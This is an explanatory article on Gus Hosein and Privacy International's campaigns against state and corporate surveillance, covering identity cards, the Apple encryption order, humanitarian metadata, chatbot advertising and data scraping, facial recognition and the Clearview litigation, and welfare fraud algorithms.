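# Gus Hosein and Privacy International on surveillance, data exploitation and AI

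## Who is Gus Hosein, and what did he take from the fight over identity cards?

Gus Hosein is the executive director of Privacy International (PI), a London charity that has campaigned since 1990 against surveillance by states and companies. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Gus Hosein* page, he holds a mathematics degree from the University of Waterloo in Canada and a University of London doctorate on the regulation of technology, and he taught at the London School of Economics (LSE) for over a decade. Accounts differ on when he took charge of PI. It seems to have been in 2012, but no earlier than the middle of the year, because the *Gus Hosein* page of CCCB, a cultural centre in Barcelona, still lists him as deputy director on 15 May 2012.

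He has worked with official bodies as well as against them. Privacy International's *Gus Hosein* page lists an evaluation for the UN refugee agency, advice to the UN's special rapporteur on terrorism and human rights, and an invitation in March 2020 to join the ethics board for the British government's Covid-19 contact tracing app. According to the World Bank's *Gus Hosein* page, he also co-wrote a report on humanitarian uses of data.

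PI investigates how governments and companies handle data and campaigns on what it finds. It also brings or joins court cases in Britain and at the European Court of Human Rights, against targets including intelligence agencies and the facial recognition company Clearview AI. It supports partner groups abroad because Hosein believes that well-informed local organisations are the most lasting protection for rights.

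Much of PI's argument uses the terms of data protection law. Personal data is any information about an identifiable living person, such as a name, a medical record or the location of a phone. Anyone who holds such data needs a lawful reason, must collect no more than the purpose requires, and must keep it accurate and secure. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets these rules in the EU, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces the UK's own version. The law treats some data as especially sensitive, including body measurements that identify a person (biometrics), such as fingerprints or facial features. If fingerprint data leaks, people can't change their fingerprints the way they could change a password.

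Function creep is the spread of a system to purposes other than the one it was built for. For example, police might years later search for suspects in a register built for employers to check who may work. Data protection law should prevent this, because it ties data to a stated purpose. But a government can write broad purposes into the law at the start or widen them later with another law. That possibility was central to the first big fight of Hosein's career.

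### The identity cards bill

Tony Blair's Labour government published its Identity Cards Bill on 29 November 2004. The LSE began a study of it in January 2005 and published the full report that June. Hosein coordinated the work with Simon Davies, who had founded PI, and Edgar Whitley, an LSE specialist in information systems. Two of the three coordinators were campaigners as well as academics, and the team took some care over this. Sixteen LSE professors oversaw the project, and the team consulted 85 people from 43 organisations, including companies that might have wanted to build the scheme. It asked those consulted to leave aside whether identity cards were right in principle.

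The card was a smaller part of the plan than the National Identity Register, a central database that would hold more than fifty categories of information on each person, including biometrics, a unique number and a log of each time anyone consulted the entry. Ministers gave the register five purposes: national security, crime, immigration control, illegal working and the efficient delivery of public services. The bill ruled out any duty to carry the card, but it let the Home Secretary, with Parliament's approval, order anyone or everyone to register. A person who missed an appointment for a biometric scan faced a penalty of up to £2,500, and the same again for each further failure.

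In *The Identity Project*, Davies, Hosein and Whitley (2005) accepted the government's aims but criticised how it planned to achieve them. They called a national identity system "supportable" in concept but the proposed one "not feasible". The people they consulted supported the concept more strongly, unanimously approving the principle of identity cards.

They objected first that the scheme had too many purposes. Identity systems in other countries had worked best with a clear and narrow purpose, and a system for detecting crime needs different data and different access from one for delivering services. They thought more border staff and ordinary police intelligence would do more than the scheme against terrorism, and that giving individuals more control over their own details would do more against identity theft. They conceded that the scheme could help against illegal working and false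 identities in the benefits system, but thought the extra gain would be small because other checks were already in place and benefit fraud of that kind was rare.

The second objection was that the register would attract attackers, because so many public and private bodies would have access to it and so much would depend on it. The team thought it might put citizens at more risk than the problems it was meant to solve. The log of checks would also give the government a record of people's daily dealings. Richard Thomas, then Information Commissioner, wrote a preface calling the central register disproportionate, and he welcomed the team's alternative design, which had neither the extensive register nor the government-held record of checks. Part of the technical answer is to store the data on a chip in the card, which can prove an entitlement on the spot without contacting a central computer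 or leaving an entry in a central log.

The Home Office planned to prevent duplicate registrations by comparing each new applicant's biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled, but nobody had used the technology on such a scale. False matches increase with the size of the register. If a system wrongly matched two strangers once in a million comparisons, an applicant to a register of 50 million people would produce about fifty false matches. Because bodies change, Davies and colleagues also expected much of the population to need a new scan every five years. They warned of trouble for people with disabilities and for older people (about 17 per cent of the population was over 65).

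### The cost, and the end of the scheme

The cost of the identity card scheme caught the public's attention. The government put the ten-year cost at £5.5 billion. Davies and colleagues put it between £10.6 billion and £19.2 billion, without counting overruns or the cost of connecting other organisations' systems.

| Ten-year cost, £ million | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuing cards | 814 | 1,015 | 1,216 |
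| Passports | 3,936 | 3,936 | 4,065 |
| Card readers, public sector | 291 | 306 | 317 |
| Building the register | 1,559 | 2,169 | 2,910 |
| Managing the register | 2,261 | 3,658 | 5,341 |
| Staff | 1,719 | 3,368 | 5,308 |
| Miscellaneous | 22 | 64 | 117 |
| Total | 10,602 | 14,516 | 19,274 |

The cards account for about £1 billion. The register and the staff account for more than £9 billion of the median estimate, and for nearly all of the difference between the low and high totals. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, attributed the gap between the estimate and the official figure to more expensive card readers, more frequent scans and the work of keeping entries up to date in *UK ID Card to cost over 435 euro per person*. The card readers' price of £3,000 to £4,000 each made headlines, but in the public sector they add only about £300 million.

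The LSE and government estimates are not perfectly comparable. It was unclear how far the government's £5.5 billion covered new biometric passports, while the LSE total includes nearly £4 billion for passports, a figure from the Passport Service. Without the passport costs, the LSE's low estimate is still £6.7 billion and its median £10.6 billion. The team's argument that ministers had underestimated the cost therefore doesn't depend on the passports, but it does depend on guesses about staffing and upkeep that nobody was ever able to check.

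Ministers conceded little. Baroness Scotland told the House of Lords in March 2005 that consultation "is one thing on which we seem to have excelled", but three months later the Home Office's identity cards unit had still not met the LSE team. Out-Law reported that Blair responded to the June report by asking the public to keep an "open mind". Parliament passed the bill in 2006.

The identity card scheme did not last. The LSE's *Scrapping costly and controversial proposals for identity cards* reports that members of both Houses cited LSE reports more than 200 times over 56 days of debate, and that only 14,670 people took up a voluntary card in the first seven months. The Conservatives and the Liberal Democrats both promised in their 2010 manifestos to end the scheme, and their coalition did so in its first bill. The LSE wrote that account to show the effect of its own research, so its claim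 to have directly influenced the outcome deserves some caution. Both parties were already hostile to the cards and had other reasons to drop them, including a large budget deficit. The strongest support for the LSE's claim comes from an opponent in the debate, the former Labour Home Secretary David Blunkett, who said that the report "changed the culture and atmosphere around, and attitudes towards, the scheme".

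Hosein and Whitley later wrote a book, *Global Challenges for Identity Policies*, and a paper, *Global Identity Policies and Technology: Do we Understand the Question?* Their general argument is that governments choose an identity technology before they have decided what problem it should solve, and that choices which look merely technical then determine how much power the state gets. The LSE similarly describes the research behind the identity project as a study of what goes wrong when technology drives policy instead of responding to it.

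### Digital ID in 2025 and 2026

The question came back in September 2025, when Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a digital identity for all citizens and legal residents. Horton (2025), in *Starmer unveils mandatory digital ID plans*, reported that employers would have to use it to check every new recruit by the end of the parliament. People would hold it on their phones but not have to carry or show it routinely. Starmer said that nobody without one would be able to work in the country.

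Supporters' case went beyond immigration. At the Home Affairs Committee's *Harnessing the potential of new digital forms of identification* (2025) hearing that November, Alexander Iosad of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, told MPs that people must now prove the same facts to the state repeatedly, and that a digital identity would let services come to them. He claimed less than Starmer had about its effect on illegal work, saying it was no "silver bullet". But he said smugglers sell forged documents that an employer can accept without leaving any record, and a universal digital check would close that gap and show inspectors where to look. Laura Foster of techUK, the technology industry's trade body, put the cost of identity fraud at over £1 billion a year and pointed out that private firms already verify millions of people who have chosen to use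 them.

Whitley, who sat beside them, agreed that digital credentials are useful but objected to one feature of the plan, the record of each right-to-work check that would apparently go to the Home Office. Once a system can keep such a record, he said, someone will find a sensible reason to keep others, such as recording each time a person proves their age to buy alcohol in order to target health campaigns. The log of 2004 had drawn the same objection, and Iosad did not really dispute it. He agreed that most of these questions were about technical architecture, and said that no country had yet got all of them right.

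Hosein commented before the plan, at a June 2025 event for the twentieth anniversary of the LSE project. If the government truly wanted an identity system that helped people, he said, "they wouldn't let the Home Office within a 100 miles from it". Biometric Update's *LSE Identity Project reflects on 20 years* reports that the system he thought people should dream of was "one where nobody's afraid to be part of it" and nobody would want to stay outside. He wanted a wide range of civil society groups to help develop it. His complaint was about who builds identity systems and for what purpose; like the 2005 report, he did not oppose the systems themselves. PI was less prominent in this round than in the last, and the campaigners who gave evidence to the committee came from Open Rights Group, Big Brother Watch and Liberty.

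The compulsory part lasted about four months. Nearly three million people signed a petition against the plan, and in January 2026 the government made digital ID one of several ways to prove a right to work. The Home Affairs Committee's *Mandatory to manageable* (2026), published on 20 May, harshly criticised the process. Horton (2026), in *Government warned digital ID 'fiasco' damaged public trust*, reported that the committee's chair, Karen Bradley, called the early attempts to explain the plan "nothing short of a fiasco". The MPs still thought that digital ID could improve public services. They also noticed that some compulsion remained. Ministers still intended to make right-to-work checks digital, so a citizen might in effect need either a passport or a digital ID to take a job.

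In July 2026 the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, dropped the scheme. *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (SC Media, 2026) gives its projected cost as £1.8 billion over three years. That has not ended the matter either. *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* (Burt, 2026) reports that certified checks by private companies were close to becoming mandatory in September, while politicians were still arguing over the design of a government wallet app.

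### The order against Apple

Hosein is also suing the Home Office in his own name, over a power that he thinks makes everyone's data easier to steal. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can secretly order a company to give the state a way to access users' data, even if the company has to remove encryption. In February 2025 the Washington Post reported such an order against Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an option that keeps the keys to a user's cloud backups on the user's own devices, where Apple cannot reach them. Apple soon began withdrawing the option in the UK. PI, Liberty and two individuals brought a claim on 13 March 2025. Leigh Day's *UK Government’s secret Apple data access order challenged* (2025) names the individuals as Gus Hosein and Ben Wizner, though the tribunal lists Hosein as Ian Hosein. In Computer Weekly's *Why I am challenging Yvette Cooper’s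 ‘secret backdoor’ order against Apple’s encryption*, he explained that in August 2024 he had found his name on a Russian foreign ministry list of people it associated with "London's hostile agenda". He had then turned on every protection his family's devices offered, including Advanced Data Protection. The government argued that even confirming the order would help hostile actors. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance, rejected that argument and confirmed that Apple had received an order. PI's legal director called the ruling "a major victory for transparency", which is fair as regards secrecy, but the tribunal has not yet decided whether the order is lawful, as the Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out. The three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), expect the full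 hearing in the first half of 2027.

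## What does "data exploitation" mean, and how does it apply to AI?

Hosein objected to the identity register mainly for reasons other than secrecy. Many people already knew most of what it would have held, such as names and addresses. In a two-hour interview recorded in Danaylov (2021), *Gus Hosein on Privacy*, he says people have privacy when they can set the terms on which they "are seen, perceived, understood" and can choose how they present themselves. Danaylov calls the definition off-the-cuff, so its exact wording shouldn't be given too much weight. But Privacy International's *Privacy matters* has a similar definition, the right to decide who we tell what and to set boundaries, and adds that privacy protects people against unjustified uses of power.

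On Hosein's definition, people can lose privacy without any secret getting out. For example, a woman may not mind that her neighbours and her phone company know when she leaves for work. But if an insurer buys five years of her phone's location data and uses it to set her premium, she loses any say in how the insurer sees her, even though each fact in the data is trivial.

People's data can be exploited even when they have consented to its collection. They usually consent once, at the start, for data they know they are handing over. Hosein's "conditions" also cover what happens later, when someone else combines that data with other records and draws conclusions.

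### From data to power

PI opposes what it calls data exploitation, the use of people's data by companies and governments to gain profit or power over them. PI had adopted the term by February 2018, when it released a three-minute explainer, *What is Data Exploitation?* It sets out its argument most fully in *A world without data exploitation*.

Hosein and Privacy International's argument starts with data that people never knowingly provide. Websites log visits, cameras and microphones record public places, and phones produce metadata, which is data about a communication or transaction, such as who, when and where, but not its content. Whoever holds the data then infers things that nobody told them. Some inferences need only simple arithmetic, such as counting how often a person calls their mother to predict whether they will repay a loan. Machine learning can infer more, including a person's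 race or future health risks, from records that look mundane. *The Humanitarian Metadata Problem* (Pirlot de Corbion, Hosein and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a customer who buys the same coffee at the same time each day. When the pattern breaks, the bank might guess that the customer has lost a job or is waking up somewhere else. Companies and governments use such inferences to decide who gets a loan or whom to investigate, and the person concerned often cannot see or correct the profile.

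Consent works best at the start, when a person types details into a form. It hardly works for metadata, because a phone can't receive calls without revealing its location to the network, and the only sure way to withhold that data is not to use the phone. People can't meaningfully agree to inferences that the data's holder hasn't thought of yet, and they can't agree on behalf of their relatives, whom a record of money transfers also exposes. By the time somebody uses the data to make a decision, refusing consent may mean going without the loan, the job or the food.

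The GDPR lists consent as one of six lawful grounds for using data. Ignacio Cofone, a professor of AI law who discussed his book in the University of Oxford's *Is Our Privacy Law Ready for the Age of AI?* (2026), thinks consent-based laws are poorly suited to an AI-driven economy. He thinks the law should focus more on how organisations use data than on how they collect it. PI wants limits on both collection and use. It also wants people to be able to see what others have inferred about them and to challenge decisions that matter.

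### What an aid payment gives away

Humanitarian aid is a hard test of these ideas because the organisations collecting the data mostly mean well and the people supplying it can rarely refuse. *Aiding Surveillance* (2013), by Hosein and Carly Nyst, described how biometric registration and other data-heavy systems in aid programmes helped governments watch and repress the people who signed up, with few legal safeguards for their data.

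The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) later commissioned PI to study the problem from an aid agency's perspective. Hosein and four PI colleagues wrote the resulting study, *The Humanitarian Metadata Problem*, with a co-author from the ICRC. They stated that the study "does not advocate for privacy or against surveillance".

Suppose an agency texts a family to tell them where to collect food. Ordinary texts have no end-to-end encryption, and in 2018 most networks still fell back on an old, weak standard for calls and texts, so an eavesdropper could intercept the message between the phone and the mast. The phone company also knows who contacted whom, when and roughly where. An encrypted messaging app hides what a message says but not who contacted whom, and the app's owner can still infer when the user sleeps and who their closest friends are. In a war, contact with the agency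 may be dangerous in itself, because it can mark someone as a member of the group the agency is helping. "We kill people based on metadata," Michael Hayden, a former director of both the US National Security Agency and the CIA, said in 2014.

When aid is paid through mobile money, the phone company holds the recipient's balance and local agents pay out the cash. She has probably shown an identity document to get her SIM card. The company records the time, place and size of each transaction, and can use these records to infer that she belongs to a group that received aid, where she moved after the crisis and who her relatives are. M-Pesa, the Kenyan service, could keep such records for up to seven years or as the law required, and its terms let it pass them to the police, intelligence agencies and the central bank, among others. It also confirmed payments in unencrypted texts that included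 the recipient's name and national identity number, which any app with permission to read her texts could see.

Pirlot de Corbion and colleagues used four invented scenarios to show how such records might hurt people:

- An agency pays a semi-nomadic group by phone after bad weather ruins its livelihood. Two years later a new regime turns on the group, and the police find its members by searching for the old payments.
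- A lender's app reads a man's texts, finds that he received aid and refuses him a loan.
- Refugees open bank accounts to receive aid, not knowing that the bank belongs to the same group as their bank at home. The group takes the money to repay their old debts.
- An agency gives a consultant anonymised records from refugees' payment cards to check for fraud. The records still reveal the refugees' seasonal movements, which could reach groups that want them gone.

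The scenarios are invented, so they show what the records make possible but not how often it happens. The authors interviewed no aid recipients, and the global technology companies they approached did not reply. Still, some elements of the scenarios are well documented. An analysis of the World Food Programme's payment cards in Lebanon showed where cardholders had moved. In 2013 journalists reported that British and American intelligence had targeted UNICEF and Médecins du Monde, a medical charity. Some international agencies have legal immunities that help them keep their own files from governments, but the banks and phone companies they hire do not.

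The agencies had good reasons for going digital. Cash lets people buy what they need instead of taking what they are given. Digital payments are easier to trace, and can bring people who previously had no way to borrow into the financial system. Agencies distributed about $2.8 billion in cash and vouchers in 2016, 40 per cent more than the year before. Alexandrine Pirlot de Corbion told Red Cross Red Crescent Magazine (2021) that funders also pressed agencies to adopt new technology and to account for scarce resources. Privacy International's *Exposing Aiding Surveillance* cites the drive to track terrorists after the attacks of September 2001 as another pressure. It says many aid workers were worried about what their organisations were doing but had little power to resist.

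In *Protecting the digital beneficiary* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Hosein feared that data would come to speak "instead of the individual". He suggested that officials would see no reason to ask a refugee about her family when her call records list the people she rings most, or about her route when the phone company can supply it. Metadata appeals to officials because it "hardly ever lies" and the person cannot stop it from being generated. His definition of privacy applies here because the refugee loses the chance to give her own account of herself. He also sharply criticised "Data for Good", the slogan under which Facebook and others offered data to aid agencies, saying that it "helps launder their business model". He knew of no institution that protected the digital person well. This was a little harsh on the ICRC, which had published a data protection handbook the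 year before, although publishing a handbook does not amount to protecting people in the field.

Pirlot de Corbion and colleagues advised agencies to find out who would receive the data before choosing a bank or phone company, and to negotiate shorter storage and a ban on sharing. They also suggested enrolling a wide mix of people, so that a list of recipients could not be used to identify members of a persecuted minority. Agencies could take these steps without giving up cash aid. There is precedent for some of this. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, agencies persuaded the government and central bank to relax the identity checks for small transfers.

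Institutions have since made at least formal changes. The UN refugee agency adopted a data protection policy after PI had trained its staff. The Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement passed a resolution called "Safeguarding Humanitarian Data", which Rodenhäuser, Staehelin and Marelli (2022), in *Safeguarding humanitarian organizations from digital threats*, cite as evidence of a consensus that attackers must spare aid organisations online as well as physically. But PI thinks that agencies still amass data with "dangerously weak" safeguards, and it admits that it never found funding for this work. Pierrick Devidal, an ICRC policy adviser, partly agrees. In *Lost in digital translation?*, he argues that competition and the wish to stay relevant still too often drive innovation in the sector, with humanitarian principles as an afterthought. When the US, Britain and France cut their aid budgets,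 PI predicted in *With Aid programmes in crisis, we risk more global surveillance* that surveillance projects would be among the aid that survived. PI based this fear on past programmes and had no figures yet to support it.

### Chatbots and advertising

PI extended the argument to generative AI on 13 June 2024 in *Generative AI won't take over the world, surveillance capitalism already has*. The article is unsigned, so it gives PI's view, though not necessarily in Hosein's words. The Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff popularised the phrase "surveillance capitalism" for business models that make money from watching people, and she has since quoted PI's work on it.

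Chatbots are expensive to run, and PI thought them "decently useful" but not revolutionary. It argued that subscriptions might not cover the cost, given the struggles of online newspapers, and that selling access to other businesses would not be enough for Google and Meta, which depend on consumers. PI concluded that ads would pay for the chatbots once the free trials ended ("It's going to be ads"). Ads based on people's behaviour require data about them.

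Privacy International's follow-up later that year, *From chatbots to adbots*, explained why chatbot ads could be more intrusive than ads beside search results. People tell a chatbot about a divorce, a child's birthday or their depression in full sentences and with context, so one company holds information that advertisers used to piece together from many websites. OpenAI said at the time that it had no current interest in putting ads into ChatGPT, but PI advised readers to take this "with a pinch of salt".

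The scepticism was justified. By May 2026, when Privacy International published a guide to ChatGPT's privacy settings, some users in the United States were seeing ads. If they turned off personalisation, the ads would be based only on the current conversation. PI's forecast was less daring than it may look, because Microsoft had long shown search ads in its own chatbot. The ads in ChatGPT also don't prove that subscriptions failed, since a company can want both kinds of income. But PI identified the business model early, when the largest company in the field was denying it.

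The article's estimate of the technology has aged much worse. It listed coding assistants among a few early uses of generative AI, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The worry about privacy still holds and is, if anything, more serious, because people confide more in a tool that is good at helping them. Gross and van Kolfschooten report in *Advertising to the distressed* that around 10 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or some 80 million people, turn to it for emotional support. Over a million discuss matters such as depression, psychosis or suicidal thoughts.

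Data can also leave a chatbot by routes other than ads inside the chat. According to *Tracking Conversations* (2026), chatbot companies use tools that analyse visits and replay users' sessions, as well as tracking for advertisers. The OECD's *Major AI Chatbots Leak User Conversations to Advertising Trackers* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, summarises a study which found that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity had passed sensitive conversation data to outside companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok. A user who types a question to a chatbot knows that the chatbot's owner will receive it, but has no reason to expect that an advertising company will too.

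### Scraped data and connected accounts

PI objects to how companies build chatbots as well as to how they fund them. Developers train the models on enormous amounts of text scraped, or copied, from the web, much of it about identifiable people. PI told the ICO that this collection can be indiscriminate and that the major models cannot uphold people's rights under the UK GDPR, which include seeing, correcting and sometimes deleting data about themselves. Models also sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data. Amnesty International's *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026) goes further and calls the systems "unlawful by design", though this is a campaign group's reading of the law rather than a court's.

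Hosein's definition helps to explain the complaint about scraping, even though most of the pages are public and nobody has revealed a secret. Someone who described an illness on a patients' forum in 2009 chose an audience, and a developer has since changed that audience without asking. The complaint is weaker about power, because training a model on billions of pages doesn't normally lead anyone to make a decision about that patient. Clearview, by contrast, scraped faces specifically to identify individuals.

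ChatGPT can read a user's files and calendar if the user links them. PI warned in its guide that attackers could exploit these links to reach personal data. It was especially concerned about the mode in which ChatGPT acts on its own, because the user then has limited control over what it does with the linked apps.

### Is the term too broad?

Critics think campaigners define AI by its worst business model. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, has called AI "a way to entrench and expand the surveillance business model". The Center for Data Innovation's *No, AI Is Not a Surveillance Technology* (2023) calls this view superficial, because many important applications, including some of generative AI, have nothing to do with surveillance. The think tank also suspects privacy groups of relabelling older technologies as AI to reopen arguments they lost.

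PI acknowledges the benefits, and its 2024 article called the use of AI in medical research "highly promising". It matters whether a benefit depends on the data that causes the harm. The benefit of cash aid mostly doesn't, because a family can spend the money just as well if the phone company deletes the record after three months. Ads in a chatbot pay for the service but don't improve its answers. Training is a harder case because the models need vast amounts of text. PI says developers should not build systems that cannot respect people's rights, which might mean doing without some models. PI does not try to weigh that loss in these articles.

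The word "exploitation" is also a problem. Banks watch for unusual spending to catch fraud, and they follow the same steps as in the abuses PI describes. They draw an inference from records the customer never thinks about, then decide to block the card. Most customers are glad of this. PI defines exploitation in terms of profit and power, and a bank gains some of both by preventing fraud, so the definition doesn't distinguish the bank from a lender who marks down aid recipients. PI's demands distinguish them better, because a customer can call the bank and get the card unblocked, while the man rejected by the lender's app may never learn why.

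The case of the semi-nomadic group is the best argument against relying on Cofone's approach of leaving collection alone and policing harmful uses. The agency collected the payment records for a good purpose, and for two years nobody misused them. Then the government changed, and a rule about proper use would have depended on the people who wanted to break it. Only deleting the records, or never creating them, would have protected the group.

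## What has Privacy International shown about AI in policing, borders and welfare?

Facial recognition can use an old photograph to find someone, even one they took for a passport or posted for friends. The software locates the face in a picture and converts it into a long list of numbers called a vector. Developers train it to produce more similar vectors for pictures of the same person than for pictures of different people. To identify someone, the software compares the vector from a new picture with stored vectors and returns those that meet a similarity threshold set by whoever runs the system. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more of the people they are looking for.

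In live facial recognition, police cameras scan everyone who walks past, and software checks each face against a watchlist within seconds so that nearby officers can stop anyone it matches. In retrospective facial recognition, the police start with a picture they already have, such as a still of a burglar from a shop's camera, and search a collection of photographs to identify the person.

Live facial recognition scans crowds of people whom nobody suspects. Retrospective use usually starts with one suspect, but the collection searched may include millions of people who never expected the police to search it. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), that police had searched Britain's passport and immigration databases in this way. PI campaigned with her group against such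 searches, and in 2025 the Home Office published guidance on handling them and announced a consultation on a legal framework. PI lists this among its achievements in *Key highlights of our 2026 results by season* (2026). The achievement is partial, since guidance on handling search requests implies that the searches will continue.

### When the match is right

Police facial recognition software used to make a lot of mistakes. Carlo told the committee that in one early year at the Notting Hill Carnival it flagged about 100 people and misidentified 99 of them. She also described watching police hold Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, for about half an hour at London Bridge after a false match. But she accepted that the Metropolitan Police's software now makes far fewer errors. Tests that the force ran with the National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant racial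 bias at a certain threshold. Carlo thought the tests were too small to settle the question, which is a reasonable objection because a small test can easily miss a real difference.

PI would object to facial recognition even if it never made a mistake. Alexandrine Pirlot de Corbion, PI's director of strategy, told the committee that there is "a clear distinction between being monitored anonymously versus being identified". An ordinary camera records that a crowd came to a demonstration, but police can use facial recognition to find out who was in it. More accurate software would identify people more reliably, and those who know they can be identified may stay at home.

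The objection is weaker if the police immediately delete the faces that match nobody, because then they have no list. In reply, Carlo asked the committee to imagine an officer at Westminster station who fingerprints every passenger and promises to throw the prints away. The comparison isn't exact, since fingerprinting delays people and a camera doesn't. Carlo thinks this convenience makes matters worse, because it lets the police check everyone.

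Lord Sewell, a committee member, argued much of the police's case for facial recognition. He said that officers already use profiling to look for people who commit knife crime, and that sufficiently accurate software would find the culprit more reliably than human instinct. Facial recognition might then spare some innocent people a search.

Big Brother Watch estimated from police figures that the police had scanned the faces of around 3 million people in 2025 by late October. Fewer than one scan in a thousand had led to an identification and an arrest. Even perfect software would match very few people in a shopping street, because most of them aren't wanted for anything. One arrest per thousand scans would still mean 3,000 arrests, which a chief constable might consider a good result. The estimate doesn't show how serious the offences were or how many of the people arrested would have been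 caught anyway, and the case for live scanning depends heavily on both.

### The Clearview case

PI's main legal fight over facial recognition is with Clearview AI, an American company that built its collection of faces by copying pictures from public web pages without asking anyone. According to the findings of fact in the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), Clearview discards pictures without faces and makes a vector for each face in the rest. It also keeps the web address and, for pictures from social media, the name on the profile. A client uploads a picture and receives up to 120 similar faces, ranked by likeness. Clearview doesn't assess how accurate the matches are. The database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022 and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. The law firm Ashfords' article *The extra-territorial reach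 of the UK GDPR* (2026) gives a more recent figure of over 60 billion.

In May 2021 PI complained about Clearview to the British and French regulators, while allied groups complained in Italy, Greece and Austria. They argued that Clearview had no lawful ground for collecting people's faces. Nobody had consented, and the groups said that posting a holiday picture does not make a person's biometric data public. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* records that all five regulators found against the company.

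| Country | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| France | December 2021 | Order to stop and delete data |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million fine for ignoring the order |
| France | May 2023 | Further €5.2 million penalty |
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million fine |
| UK | May 2022 | £7,552,800 fine and deletion order, under appeal |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million fine and deletion order |
| Austria | May 2023 | Practices unlawful, no fine |

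Clearview AI's fines outside the UK total €65.2 million. Privacy International's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* says that, as far as PI knows, the company has paid none of it.

The British fine was less than half the £17 million the ICO had first proposed. Clearview appealed, and in October 2023, 17 months after the fine was issued, the First-tier Tribunal annulled both the fine and the deletion order. It ruled only that the ICO had no power over the company, which had no British office, without deciding whether Clearview had treated people's data lawfully. Clearview's only British clients had made 721 searches during a trial that ended in March 2020.

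UK data protection law applies to a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. The first tribunal accepted that Clearview's use of data met this test, because its clients used the results to monitor people. But the law also excludes certain state activities, such as protecting national security, and the tribunal thought this exclusion covered Clearview because its clients were foreign police and security agencies.

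PI intervened when the ICO appealed, and in October 2025 three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision. They held that the exclusion covers only activities that EU member states have kept under their own control. Clearview is a private company, and having governments as customers doesn't exempt it. The judges rejected Clearview's arguments that its work "intersects" with the core functions of foreign states and that regulating it would show those states too little respect. They also decided that Clearview itself monitors people, because its system collects and sorts pictures of them for later use. They compared it to a security camera, which monitors people from the moment it starts recording, whether or not anyone looks at the footage.

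Tom West, a programme director at PI, said it would be "a massive problem" if police and security agencies could outsource intrusive work to companies outside the law. This seems right, because an agency could then avoid the rules on collecting images of faces by paying a company to do it. PI was less careful when it wrote that the judges had agreed with the ICO's interpretation as well as PI's. The judges reached the result the ICO wanted, but they rejected both the ICO's and Clearview's readings of the exclusion.

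The ruling settled only that the ICO had the power to act. The judges sent the question of whether Clearview broke the law back to the First-tier Tribunal, so the headline of Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI clarifies GDPR scope* overstated the result. The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal on 19 December, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal listed the case for three days from 19 October 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. PI intervened again, and argued that only governments can claim the protection that international law gives to states. The judges may not need to rule on that argument, because PI says the appeal must fail if they agree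 that Clearview itself monitors people.

Pirlot de Corbion gave the parliamentary committee a simpler account three weeks after the Upper Tribunal's ruling. She said that PI had been "able to get an order that it must delete that data", including the data of people in the UK. Listeners could easily have concluded that Clearview had deleted the data or soon would. The ICO did make such an order in 2022, after PI's complaint, but Clearview is still contesting it, and no court has yet decided whether it was justified.

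Clearview says it copies only what people have already made public, to help the police identify suspects and victims. Its programs don't bypass passwords. Its own general crawler obeys websites that tell search engines to keep out, but the company has also used contractors' programs that ignore such instructions. Its general counsel called the ICO's appeal "meritless". Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview argued at the October hearing that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end the business.

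The lawyer's warning about the business may not be an exaggeration. After a settlement in Illinois in 2022, Clearview blocked pictures whose data placed them in that state. But only about 2 per cent of its pictures carried a location, so it would struggle to work out which faces belong to people in the UK. That is also a reason to object to the database, because a company that doesn't know whose faces it holds can't easily tell those people that it has them.

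### Benefits and immigration

Unlike someone the police stop in the street, a person an algorithm selects for a benefits check may not know it has happened, because they may see only a letter asking for documents. Much of PI's effort on automated decision-making, the use of software to make or largely determine a decision about a person, therefore goes into trying to find out what departments are using.

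In 2019 PI revealed that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was using an algorithm to pick out people for fraud investigations. The algorithm uses information about claimants to produce a list of suspicious cases, which investigators then pursue. PI did not show how often it was wrong. Carlo told the committee that Big Brother Watch had found a DWP algorithm that wrongly flagged 200,000 people for reviews. She then said that "a significant proportion" of those flagged were wrongly flagged, so it is unclear whether the 200,000 includes only the mistakes or everyone flagged.

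Even a good algorithm is likely to make many mistakes, because most claimants are honest. Suppose that 2 per cent of a million claims are fraudulent, and that an algorithm catches 80 per cent of the frauds while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the honest claims. It will flag 16,000 frauds and 49,000 honest people. That list may still be useful to an investigator who treats each name as something to check. But Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International told the committee that officials tend to treat such results as knowledge when they are only estimates. If the department stops payments while it investigates, about three-quarters of the people who lose their income will be honest claimants.

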